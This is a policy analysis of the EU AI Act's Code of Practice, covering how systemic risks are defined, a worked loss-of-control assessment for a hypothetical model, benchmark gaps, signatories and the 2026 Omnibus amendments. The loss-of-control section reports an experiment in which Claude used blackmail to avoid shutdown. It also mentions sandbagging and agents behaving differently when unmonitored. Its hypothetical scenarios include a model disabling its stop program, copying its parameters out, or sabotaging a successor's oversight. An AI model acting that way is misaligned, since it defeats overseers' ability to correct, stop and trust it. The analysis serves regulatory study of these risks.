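In a statement published with the final text of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs wrote that "the core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had drafted the chapter for only 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models might exceed the compute threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to make clear that the extra duties covered only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". The Code's requirements for testing, outside assessment and security would be excessive for a company whose model could do nothing new.

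Their argument depends on the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways of reading it:

- **By category.** A risk is systemic only if its whole category is absent from less advanced models. This would exclude discrimination, because small models discriminate too. But older models can also give some help with cyberattacks and weapons, so the same reading would remove most of the risks that the drafters kept.
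- **By level.** A risk is systemic if the most advanced models make it significantly greater. A frontier model that helps an amateur with a pathogen much more than older models do would qualify, although older models offered some help. A danger that is just as great in older models would not qualify, however serious it was.
- **By shared ability.** A risk is systemic if it comes from an ability that the most advanced models have, even if other models have it too. Generating text would be enough, and large-scale discrimination could easily qualify.

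The three scholars would prefer a more open rule, like shared ability, but conclude that the reading by level fits the law best. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which are both matters of degree, and under Recital 110 systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. The Act also identifies high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough.

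This supports the chairs' general position well, but it does not settle whether discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk. An employer that used an older model to rank CVs might now let an advanced one find candidates, interview them and reject most of them without human review. Even if each decision were no more biased than before, the new abilities would let the bias affect more people at more stages. An AI company could reply that the employer caused the increase by removing human review. The newer model might also be less biased, so the overall risk could fall. Under the reading by level, discrimination is therefore a systemic risk for some models and not for others, depending on the evidence.

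Discrimination may also fail to meet the requirement of "a significant impact on the Union market", since it can violate people's dignity without disturbing trade, and its economic effects may be indirect. Hacker and colleagues answer that EU law constitutes the market partly through fundamental rights, so serious damage to those rights can count as damage to the market. They concede that the wording does not settle the point. A court could accept their argument, since protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's stated aims.

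The drafters' earlier text also makes it hard to say that the law forced the change. In December they had selected their main risks using considerations from Article 3(65), including whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, and they had included large-scale illegal discrimination. The definition did not change between December and March. The drafters may have read it more carefully and corrected a mistake, but the episode suggests that the definition left them a choice.

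They also applied their reasons unevenly. Older models can produce manipulative messages too, yet manipulation stayed on the main list. Other laws also deal with manipulation. The AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections. The March entry on manipulation even referred to the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices. The best defence of the distinction is that models may become considerably more persuasive as they improve, whereas there is no obvious reason why better models should discriminate more.

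None of the other rules the drafters named as covering discrimination clearly requires a model's developer to assess and reduce a bias that dozens of tools inherit from the model. The December draft had addressed this problem. The AI Act's high-risk rules, since postponed, put duties on the firm that builds a CV-screening tool, and the GDPR gives a rejected applicant some rights over automated decisions.

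Making a risk optional in the Code could not make it optional under Article 55, so one part of the critics' complaint was too strong. The preamble to the March draft acknowledged that providers had to assess and mitigate systemic risks even where the Code contained no commitment to do so. In practice, though, a company that follows the Code will have done what the Commission regards as adequate, and it would have little reason to look for more risks.

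### Five types of risk and four specified risks

In July the drafters kept the main list of four risks but gave risks to fundamental rights more weight. The final Code names five types of systemic risk, matching the effects listed in Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories must identify systemic risks in two ways.

For the five types, a signatory lists the risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic. It "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, the environment and the concentration of power. It must also consider what it knows about its own and similar models, including past incidents, and relevant information from the AI Office. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which risks meet the conditions in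 Article 3(65).

This test does not apply to the four specified risks. Every signatory must treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as systemic risks and analyse them. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the four as risks that "require particular attention", which understates how differently they are treated. A company that believes its model is far too weak to escape human control must still examine the possibility.

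Suppose the same company learns that screening tools built on its model rank women lower. Because non-discrimination is among the examples, the company should put the problem on its initial list. If it then finds that older and smaller models are just as biased, it may conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code would then require no further analysis of the bias and no measures against it, although anti-discrimination law would still apply to employers using the tools. The company has to keep track of its key decisions and explain them if the AI Office asks.

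The critics had won some changes since March. The examples were no longer marked for "potential consideration". The drafters had expanded the Code's list of risk sources to include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement" of fundamental rights, and gave disregard for those rights as an example of a model's misalignment with human values. But they did not return discrimination to the main list, where it had been in December.

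Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise and criticise it for a "fundamental rights gap". They note that the four specified risks are largely traditional AI safety concerns, and that fundamental rights hardly appear outside the entry on manipulation. That entry mentions effects on democratic processes and fundamental rights, including the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity or disability. The scholars accept that discrimination can still be considered under the five types of risk, but doubt that providers and the AI Office will pay much attention to it there.

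Their doubt is reasonable, because the company that decides whether a rights risk is systemic is also the one that would have to do the extra work. But some of their evidence points to a limit in the Act more than in the Code. They cite image models well behind the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures of real women. The harm is serious and widespread, but under the reading of Article 3(65) they consider correct, a risk does not count as systemic if less advanced models pose it to the same degree. Listing it in the Code would not have changed that, and the duties for models with systemic risk would not have applied to most of those image models. Hacker and colleagues therefore propose that lawmakers amend the Act so that its definition of systemic risk no longer depends on how advanced a model is. Separate criteria, such as compute, capability or company size, would then determine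 which providers have the duties.

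## How the Code has developers assess loss of control

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and their six vice-chairs, 2025) requires every signatory to assess the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, even temporarily. If a model ignores one stop command in fifty, for example, its operators cannot reliably shut it down. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes a narrower definition from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. Under that definition, AI systems must operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A model that ignored one stop command but obeyed the next would not meet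 it. The Code's lower threshold suits a procedure meant to prevent harm, because a company that waited until it could not regain control would act too late.

Researchers also use the term for different events. According to Barrett and colleagues, some mean that a powerful system suddenly escapes from a laboratory, and others mean that society slowly becomes more dependent on AI. Some writers separate active loss of control, in which a system undermines its operators, from passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising it properly. The Code's definition mostly lists active causes, such as deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. A team that approves a model's work without reading it has arguably also lost the ability to direct the model, but a company that worked only from the definition's examples could overlook this.

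### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk, including a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. A capability is something a model can do, such as copying itself or recognising that someone is testing it. A propensity is something it tends to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of hallucinating, or presenting false information as fact. An affordance is something the model's surroundings allow it to do, for instance because it can use tools or nobody checks its work.

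Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that involved all three. The American AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to the emails of a simulated company. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The capability was modest, since Claude only had to read emails and draw conclusions from them. The propensity was to use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The affordance was access to the inbox, which contained the shutdown plan and the personal information.

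A company needs to look for each of these differently. An exam-style test can reveal a capability, but a propensity may appear only when testers give the model an opportunity to act on it. The remedies also differ. Anthropic could have closed the inbox in a minute, but it is harder to verify that training has stopped a model from resisting shutdown. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which AI agents seemed to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently when they did not.

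### One model through the procedure

Suppose a company is training Heron, a model that can write and run software for days with little supervision. The company plans to sell access to Heron and use it on its own codebase. The Code specifies some parts of the loss-of-control assessment in detail and leaves others to the company.

| Step | What the Code specifies | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
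| Safety framework | Contents, deadlines and a review at least every 12 months | The criteria, and when to run extra tests |
| Identifying risks | Loss of control is always included | The scenarios, their number and their detail |
| Risk modelling | State-of-the-art methods that build on the scenarios | Which method to use |
| Evaluation | Scientific rigour, realistic conditions, qualified testers | The tests and how to score them |
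| Estimate | Probability and severity of harm | Whether to use numbers or words |
| Acceptance | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and which risks are acceptable |
| Mitigation | Safeguards that withstand attack, and a list of security aims | Most of the safeguards |
| Reporting | Contents and deadlines | The argument that the risk is acceptable |

The company first writes a safety framework, its general policy for assessing and reducing systemic risks. If it learns on 1 March that Heron's training will cross the Act's compute threshold, it has until 15 March to notify the Commission. If it notifies on 15 March, it must approve the framework by 12 April or two weeks before release, whichever is earlier. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

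In the framework, the company describes the safeguards it would need at each level of risk and estimates when one of its models will reach the next level. It also has to state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed. The framework sets "trigger points" for lighter tests during development. For example, the company might test Heron every month and again when it first gives the model internet access.

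These lighter tests do not have to meet the Code's full standards for evaluations, though the company must test more thoroughly if they give it reason to. The full assessment is due before the model goes on the market, but by then Heron may have been working on the company's own code for months. This is a particular weakness for loss of control, because a model inside the company may have a better chance of gaining access to its own parameters than one that customers use through an interface.

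Next, the company writes scenarios of how it might lose control of Heron. In one, Heron edits the program that would stop it, because stopping would leave its task unfinished. In another, engineers use Heron to write training code for the next model, and Heron adds changes that make its successor harder to supervise. The company might also consider a passive scenario, in which engineers get so used to Heron's good work that they approve whatever it produces.

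The company then has to model the risk by setting out the steps by which each scenario could happen. The Code does not name a method. Barrett and colleagues propose System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, the processes they control, and the signals between them, and look for ways a controller could take the wrong action.

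In the passive scenario, the engineers would be the controller and would get some of their information from Heron's summaries of its own work. STPA would show that control can fail without any component breaking, because the engineers could follow their rules exactly and still approve a harmful change if the summaries left it out. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have worked out the method only for a simple control system. They have not fully addressed cooperating agents or self-improving systems, which both matter for the more serious scenarios.

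### Bringing out what the model can do

An evaluation can underestimate a model if the testers do not try hard enough or if the model performs badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code therefore requires "model elicitation", technical work to bring out everything the model is likely to be able to do. Testers should give Heron the tools it will have in use and may have to train it further for the test. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to its chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

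For Heron, testers might build an isolated copy of the company's network, with a dummy file in place of the model's parameters. To measure capability, they could instruct Heron to send the file to an outside server without setting off an alarm, and it might succeed in 12 of 100 runs. They could then measure its propensity by giving it 100 ordinary programming tasks in the same network, and might find that it never tries to move the file.

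The second result is weaker than it looks. If Heron tried to move the file in 3% of tasks, testers would still have almost a 5% chance of seeing no attempt in 100 independent runs (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). To show with similar confidence that the rate was below one in a million, they would need about three million runs without an attempt, and a popular model may carry out more tasks than that. The calculation also assumes that Heron behaves the same in the test as elsewhere. The Code mentions large enough samples as one way to show that an evaluation is sound, but sets no minimum.

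The company must then estimate the probability and severity of harm. The Code accepts estimates in numbers or in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. Because the 100 runs can establish so little, a verbal estimate may reflect the evidence better than a precise percentage, but it is also harder for the AI Office to dispute.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

For each of the four specified risks, a signatory to the Code must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The signatory must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, but it decides what level is acceptable because neither the Code nor Article 55 sets one.

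Heron's company might place a model in the lowest tier if the model cannot get the parameters out even when told to, in the middle tier if it sometimes can, and in the highest if it usually can. Heron succeeded in 12 of 100 runs, so it belongs in the middle tier. The company must also add a safety margin, because its testers may have missed some of Heron's abilities and its safeguards may fail. The company might decide that the middle tier is acceptable as long as Heron cannot reach the real parameters and a separate program monitors it.

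One company could refuse to release a model that succeeded in 5% of runs, while another might require no extra safeguards below 50%, and both could be following the same procedure. The drafters had some reason to leave the choice open, because there was no agreed measure of control over a model and a figure chosen in 2025 might soon have been useless. But the company that decides whether the risk is acceptable also earns money from the release. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that wide discretion for providers could weaken the limits on AI agents. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasons, but it has no official level of risk to compare them with.

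A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable has to hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary. The Code applies this rule to development and use as well as release, so a signatory cannot comply by keeping a dangerous model in-house and using it there as before. It has to add safeguards and then repeat the assessment, and CSET notes that this continues until every identified risk is acceptable.

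The Code distinguishes safety mitigations, which change what a model does or who can use it, from security mitigations, which protect its parameters. Heron's company could train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its output, or open access gradually. The company would then have to test whether Heron could switch off the monitoring program.

For security, the company must plan for attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It must also protect the model against "insider threats", which in the Code include AI models as well as disgruntled employees. To guard against a model that tries to copy itself out, the Code specifies a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model can run code without reaching the rest of the network. Signatories may replace this with another measure that achieves the same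 aim. The security duties do not apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

Under the Code, the executive who monitors risk management should not also run research or product development, although a small company may have a simpler arrangement. The company should not punish employees who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks.

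### Outside evaluators and the report to the AI Office

Besides running its own tests, the company must normally have qualified outside evaluators, independent of it in finances and management, test Heron for loss of control. There are two exceptions. The first applies if the company looks for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none who are qualified. The company may then proceed without them but must take the added uncertainty into account. Companies may need this exception often because the field has few specialists.

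The second exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed or one on the market before the drafters published the chapter. The new model must score no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no change that would materially increase the risk. This saves companies from repeating expensive work on minor versions. For loss of control, however, the exception's value depends on whether quick benchmarks measure the relevant abilities.

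Before releasing Heron, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what conditions would make the risk unacceptable. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of Heron's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. It also describes how it uses Heron to develop or supervise other models, and how it expects to develop Heron further over the next six months.

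The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code therefore does not give officials time to study the evidence before the public can use the model, and the company does not have to wait for their approval. The public may see less than officials do, since signatories publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

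### After release

The company keeps monitoring Heron after release, including in products it runs itself. It must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential data. It can normally delay publication of those findings by no more than 30 business days. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed.

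The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets the deadline for a company's first report of an incident according to the kind of harm. The period starts when the company knows, or reasonably suspects, that there is a causal link between its model and the incident.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
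| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model parameters out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It keeps the records for at least five years.

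Suppose that Heron copies its parameters to a rented server, and engineers delete the copy before it does any harm. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm done, so its definition might not cover this, but the Code's five-day category expressly includes a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage. A company reluctant to report the incident could still object that, under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions take precedence. The objection is arguable, but accepting it would leave the drafters' reference to self-copying with little effect.

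If Heron had only tried to copy itself and failed, the attempt would be a near miss under the Code, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code sets no deadline for reporting near misses. A near miss may require the company to review its framework or update its Model Report, so the AI Office could still learn of it later. Failed attempts would be among the most useful warnings of loss of control, and breaches by AI agents in 2026 made what companies must report a practical question.

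### Can companies carry out the assessment?

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether the AI industry's usual tests cover the Code's sources of risk. They reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find which benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) the companies used. They selected five of these and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

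Experts first labelled 597 of the questions by hand according to which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each one tested. The team then compared three language models' labels with the experts' and used the model that matched them best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full set. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

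Only 844 questions, or 0.4%, concerned loss of control. Of these, 813 were about misalignment with human intentions, and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories. The other 31 dealt with power-seeking (15), a model's reasoning about itself (11) and autonomy (5). None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. More than 100,000 questions tested for hallucination, though often only because a wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination.

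Labelling errors are unlikely to have hidden many relevant tests. The choice of benchmarks matters more, because Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests and specialised evaluations, including confidential ones that companies commission from organisations such as METR and Apollo. A written question is also a poor way to find out whether a model would evade its supervisors. The study therefore shows that a company cannot assess loss of control with the common public benchmarks, and that outsiders have little basis for comparing one company's results with another's. It does not rule out that companies can assess loss of control with other tests.

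The finding also casts doubt on the exception for "similarly safe or safer" models. If the quick benchmarks don't test the ability to evade oversight, two models can get the same scores even though one is much better at it. The company must still look for other signs of increased risk, but those depend on what it already knows.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) analyses more than 40 regulatory documents from several parts of the world, including the AI Act and the Code. It finds that they set detailed requirements for the structure of risk assessments but give companies too little practical guidance on carrying them out. The finding concerns AI regulation in general, but it fits the Code's treatment of risk modelling, which requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods without specifying which methods those are. The overview wrongly describes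 the Code's trigger points as compute thresholds, when a company can also tie them to dates, stages of development or a model's access to tools.

More detailed instructions would not solve every problem, because a model that does well in one test may fail in another setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude lost money. Months later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and a second AI agent as supervisor, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

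The Code's evaluation standards address this difficulty by requiring "external validity", meaning that test results should be a good guide to behaviour outside the test. A developer can try to meet this requirement by copying the conditions of use as closely as possible. But the developer cannot copy every customer's setup, so Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that managing the risks of agents has to continue during use. The Code's monitoring duties partly meet this need, but the developer often depends on its customers to report what happened.

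### How far the Code goes beyond companies' own policies

Some developers had safety policies before the Code. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, for example, tracked model autonomy. A critic could say the Code only has companies write down what they were already doing, with the limits they would have chosen themselves.

A company can interpret and change a purely voluntary policy as it likes, whereas a signatory to the Code gives the AI Office its full framework and explains every change to it. A signatory that ignores its own criteria loses its recognised way of showing that it complies with Article 55, which is binding. The Code also applies to every signatory, including those that previously had a weak voluntary policy or none.

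The Code most clearly improves on industry practice in outside checks and incident reporting. Prandi and colleagues write that industry lagged in formally assessing whether safety measures were adequate and in reporting incidents. The Code requires signatories to review the adequacy of their framework at least once a year and to report incidents by fixed deadlines. Some companies already paid for outside tests, but these were often confidential. Signatories must give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to existing confidentiality duties, and let the evaluators control what they publish.

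The Code is less certain to raise the level of safety itself. A signatory can still loosen its risk tiers if it records the change and gives reasons. Many of the requirements refer to the "state of the art", which the drafters define as going beyond best practice, and this should make it harder for a signatory to fall behind competitors. But best practice means the methods that providers of such models accept as best. If they all came to accept weaker ones, the AI Office would have to argue from research that they should do better.

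The drafters acknowledge in the chapter's objectives that following the procedure also does not prove that a company has complied with the law. The AI Office could accept that Heron's company completed every step and still find its safeguards inadequate.

### Where fundamental rights enter the procedure

A company considers fundamental rights mainly when it searches for risks beyond the four specified ones, and the procedure's treatment of rights is weakest there. Suppose a customer builds a CV-screening tool on Heron, and the tool ranks women lower. The Code lists discriminatory bias as a source of risk, but Heron's company can end its assessment by concluding that such bias is not specific to the most advanced models. It must still describe in its Model Report how it carried out the search. The Code includes interviews and consultations with the public, including vulnerable groups, among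 the ways to learn about a model's effects, but the company may choose other methods.

If the company decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, the procedure is almost as demanding as it is for loss of control. The company must evaluate Heron for it, involve outside evaluators unless an exception applies, and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable. The company must define measurable tiers for loss of control, but it may use other criteria for discrimination if tiers are unsuitable. This flexibility is reasonable, because no single score can show whether a model treats people fairly, but it also gives the company more room to decide in its own favour.

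More test questions exist for discriminatory bias, where the Code requires less, than for loss of control. Prandi and colleagues counted 56,249 questions about bias and 844 about loss of control. About 96% of the bias questions came from a single benchmark, which covers nine protected characteristics and reflects a mainly Western view of bias, so they don't test for bias completely. Heron's company could still start measuring bias with them immediately, but it would have to build or commission most of its tests for loss of control.

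Incident reporting is stricter, because signatories have to report a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights if their model directly or indirectly led to it, even if they never classed the risk as systemic. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets no minimum number of victims for such a breach. If Heron's company learned that the screening tool had unlawfully rejected women because of the model's bias, it would have 15 days to tell the AI Office. But it would first have to find out, and a rejected applicant may not know that software ranked her CV or which company's model it used.

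## Who signed, and how the rights rules were postponed, July 2025 to July 2026

The finished Code had no signing deadline, but the European Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025 so that the AI Office would know who intended to follow it. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, endorsed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Digital Policy Alert (2025) counts twelve commitments in the endorsed text. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's opinion covers Article 55 as well as Article 53, so the endorsement includes the safety chapter.

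### Who signed, and why

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. At least one small signatory, Accexible, was on the list in April 2026 but no longer there by September.

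The safety chapter matters only to the few providers of models with systemic risk, so which leading developers signed is a better measure of support for the catastrophe provisions than the number of signatures. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI accepted the whole Code. Meta refused all of it, and the best-known Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not on the list of signatories.

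Signatories gave mostly practical reasons. OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and to expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. A Reuters report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that his company would probably sign and that he welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Mistral had joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the whole Act by two years. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company wanted the rules, since Article 55 binds the company either way and following the Code may be the cheapest way to comply.

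Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). The complaint about scope has some basis, since the Code provides for outside evaluators and fixed deadlines for incident reports, which Article 55 doesn't mention. Legal uncertainty is a weaker reason not to sign. Meta's Llama 3 405B is well above the compute threshold by the usual estimate, so Meta must find its own way to comply with Article 55. That probably leaves it with more uncertainty than a signatory has, although it has until August 2027 to make that model comply.

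On 31 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The company said it supported AI safety but considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). It must show by other adequate means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

Six months later, xAI's chatbot Grok was at the centre of a dispute about fundamental rights. Manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material had appeared on X, Musk's social network. The Commission responded in January 2026 with formal proceedings against X, which it based on the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The images did not fall under any of the four specified systemic risks, so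 the chapter that xAI had signed did not automatically require it to analyse them.

### What a signatory shows the public

OpenAI has outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The report appeared on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin enforcement. The outline is the company's own account of its compliance. The evidence behind it goes to the AI Office, and the Code requires only limited public summaries.

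OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework gives some idea of how the company would have had to adapt to the Code. The framework covered part of loss of control but had no category for discrimination or privacy, so OpenAI had to extend its analysis of loss of control and add a search for risks to rights. Its documents may still contain measurable tiers for loss of control and only a short explanation of why discrimination needs no further work.

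### The Omnibus becomes law

Technology companies had long complained that the EU's digital rules were too burdensome. In July 2025, IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* already mentioned a possible revision in an "omnibus", a single law that simplifies existing rules. The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, four months after refusing the two-year delay.

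The Parliament voted on its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Negotiators expected a deal in late April, but a disagreement about Annex I, the list of products that EU safety law already covers, delayed it (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They met again on 6 May, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed the agreement a week later (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026). The Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

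The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. The lawmakers gave the approaching date as their reason for bringing it into force three days after publication. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the Omnibus the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

### What changed for high-risk systems

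The rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, policing and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postpones them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. It postpones the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The delay exempts some products permanently, because a high-risk system that a company sells before the rules apply stays outside them unless its design changes significantly. The lawmakers explain in a recital that selling one unit is enough. If a firm sells a single copy of its CV-screening tool in November 2027, it can still sell the same version in 2029 without any of the high-risk duties. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Each month of postponement therefore leaves people unprotected for longer and allows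 more products to become exempt.

The postponement also covers the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, the part of the Act that deals most directly with rights. Before first using a high-risk system, certain organisations must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, and what they will do if that harm occurs. They must report the results to a national authority. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that screens job applicants with AI would have to make the assessment, but a supermarket doing the same would not.

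Lawmakers kept Article 27 but made it easier to comply with. An organisation can now refer to relevant parts of the impact assessment that data-protection law requires, and the AI Office must supply a questionnaire, including an automated tool. The first assessments are due in December 2027.

The postponement also affects small firms' dealings with their suppliers. Article 25 requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give the system's provider. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking this duty. If the maker of the CV-screening tool needs details about the underlying model to find out why the tool ranks women lower, Article 25 gives it a legal claim to them. But Article 25 is one of the postponed high-risk rules, so the firm can't make this claim until December 2027. Until then, it depends on the more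 general documentation that the model's provider must supply under Article 53.

### New bans, and a permission to look for bias

The Omnibus also adds protection for rights, on a faster schedule. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the two together as the ninth prohibited practice. The other eight have applied since February 2025.

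The ban covers systems built for this purpose, such as "nudification" apps. It also covers other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the prohibited material.

The ban applies to any system, however weak its model, so it covers a harm that, as Hacker and colleagues had pointed out, the systemic-risk rules mostly miss. Lawmakers dealt with this one harm through the ban and did not change the definition.

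The Omnibus also changes the rules on using sensitive data to test for bias. To find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a developer may need to know people's ethnicity, which data-protection law treats as sensitive. The 2024 text let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose under strict conditions. The Omnibus extends this permission to developers of other systems and of models, including general-purpose models, but explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

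### What changed for general-purpose models

Lawmakers amended other provisions of the Act but not Articles 51 to 55, so the definition of a model with systemic risk, the provider's duties and their dates are the same as in 2024.

The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. It now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. In a recital, the EU justifies this change by noting that codes "have limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity. This slightly supports Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty.

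Besides supervising systems that a provider builds on its own models, the AI Office now supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For those systems, it can inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. National authorities still supervise some sensitive uses, including AI for critical infrastructure and the courts. Lawmakers added a requirement that the Office have adequate resources, including permanent technical staff, but left the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

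### When each part applies

| Date | What begins to apply | Date in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight prohibited practices, such as social scoring | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties of Article 55 | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes | Same |
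| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Not included |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already sold before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | Same |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses; fundamental rights impact assessment | 2 August 2026 |
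| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities | Same |

Under the 2024 text, the systemic-risk duties applied 12 months before the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring tools. The Omnibus widened that gap to 28 months. The Commission's powers to enforce the model rules were originally due to begin on the same day in August 2026 as the high-risk rules, which now start 16 months later.

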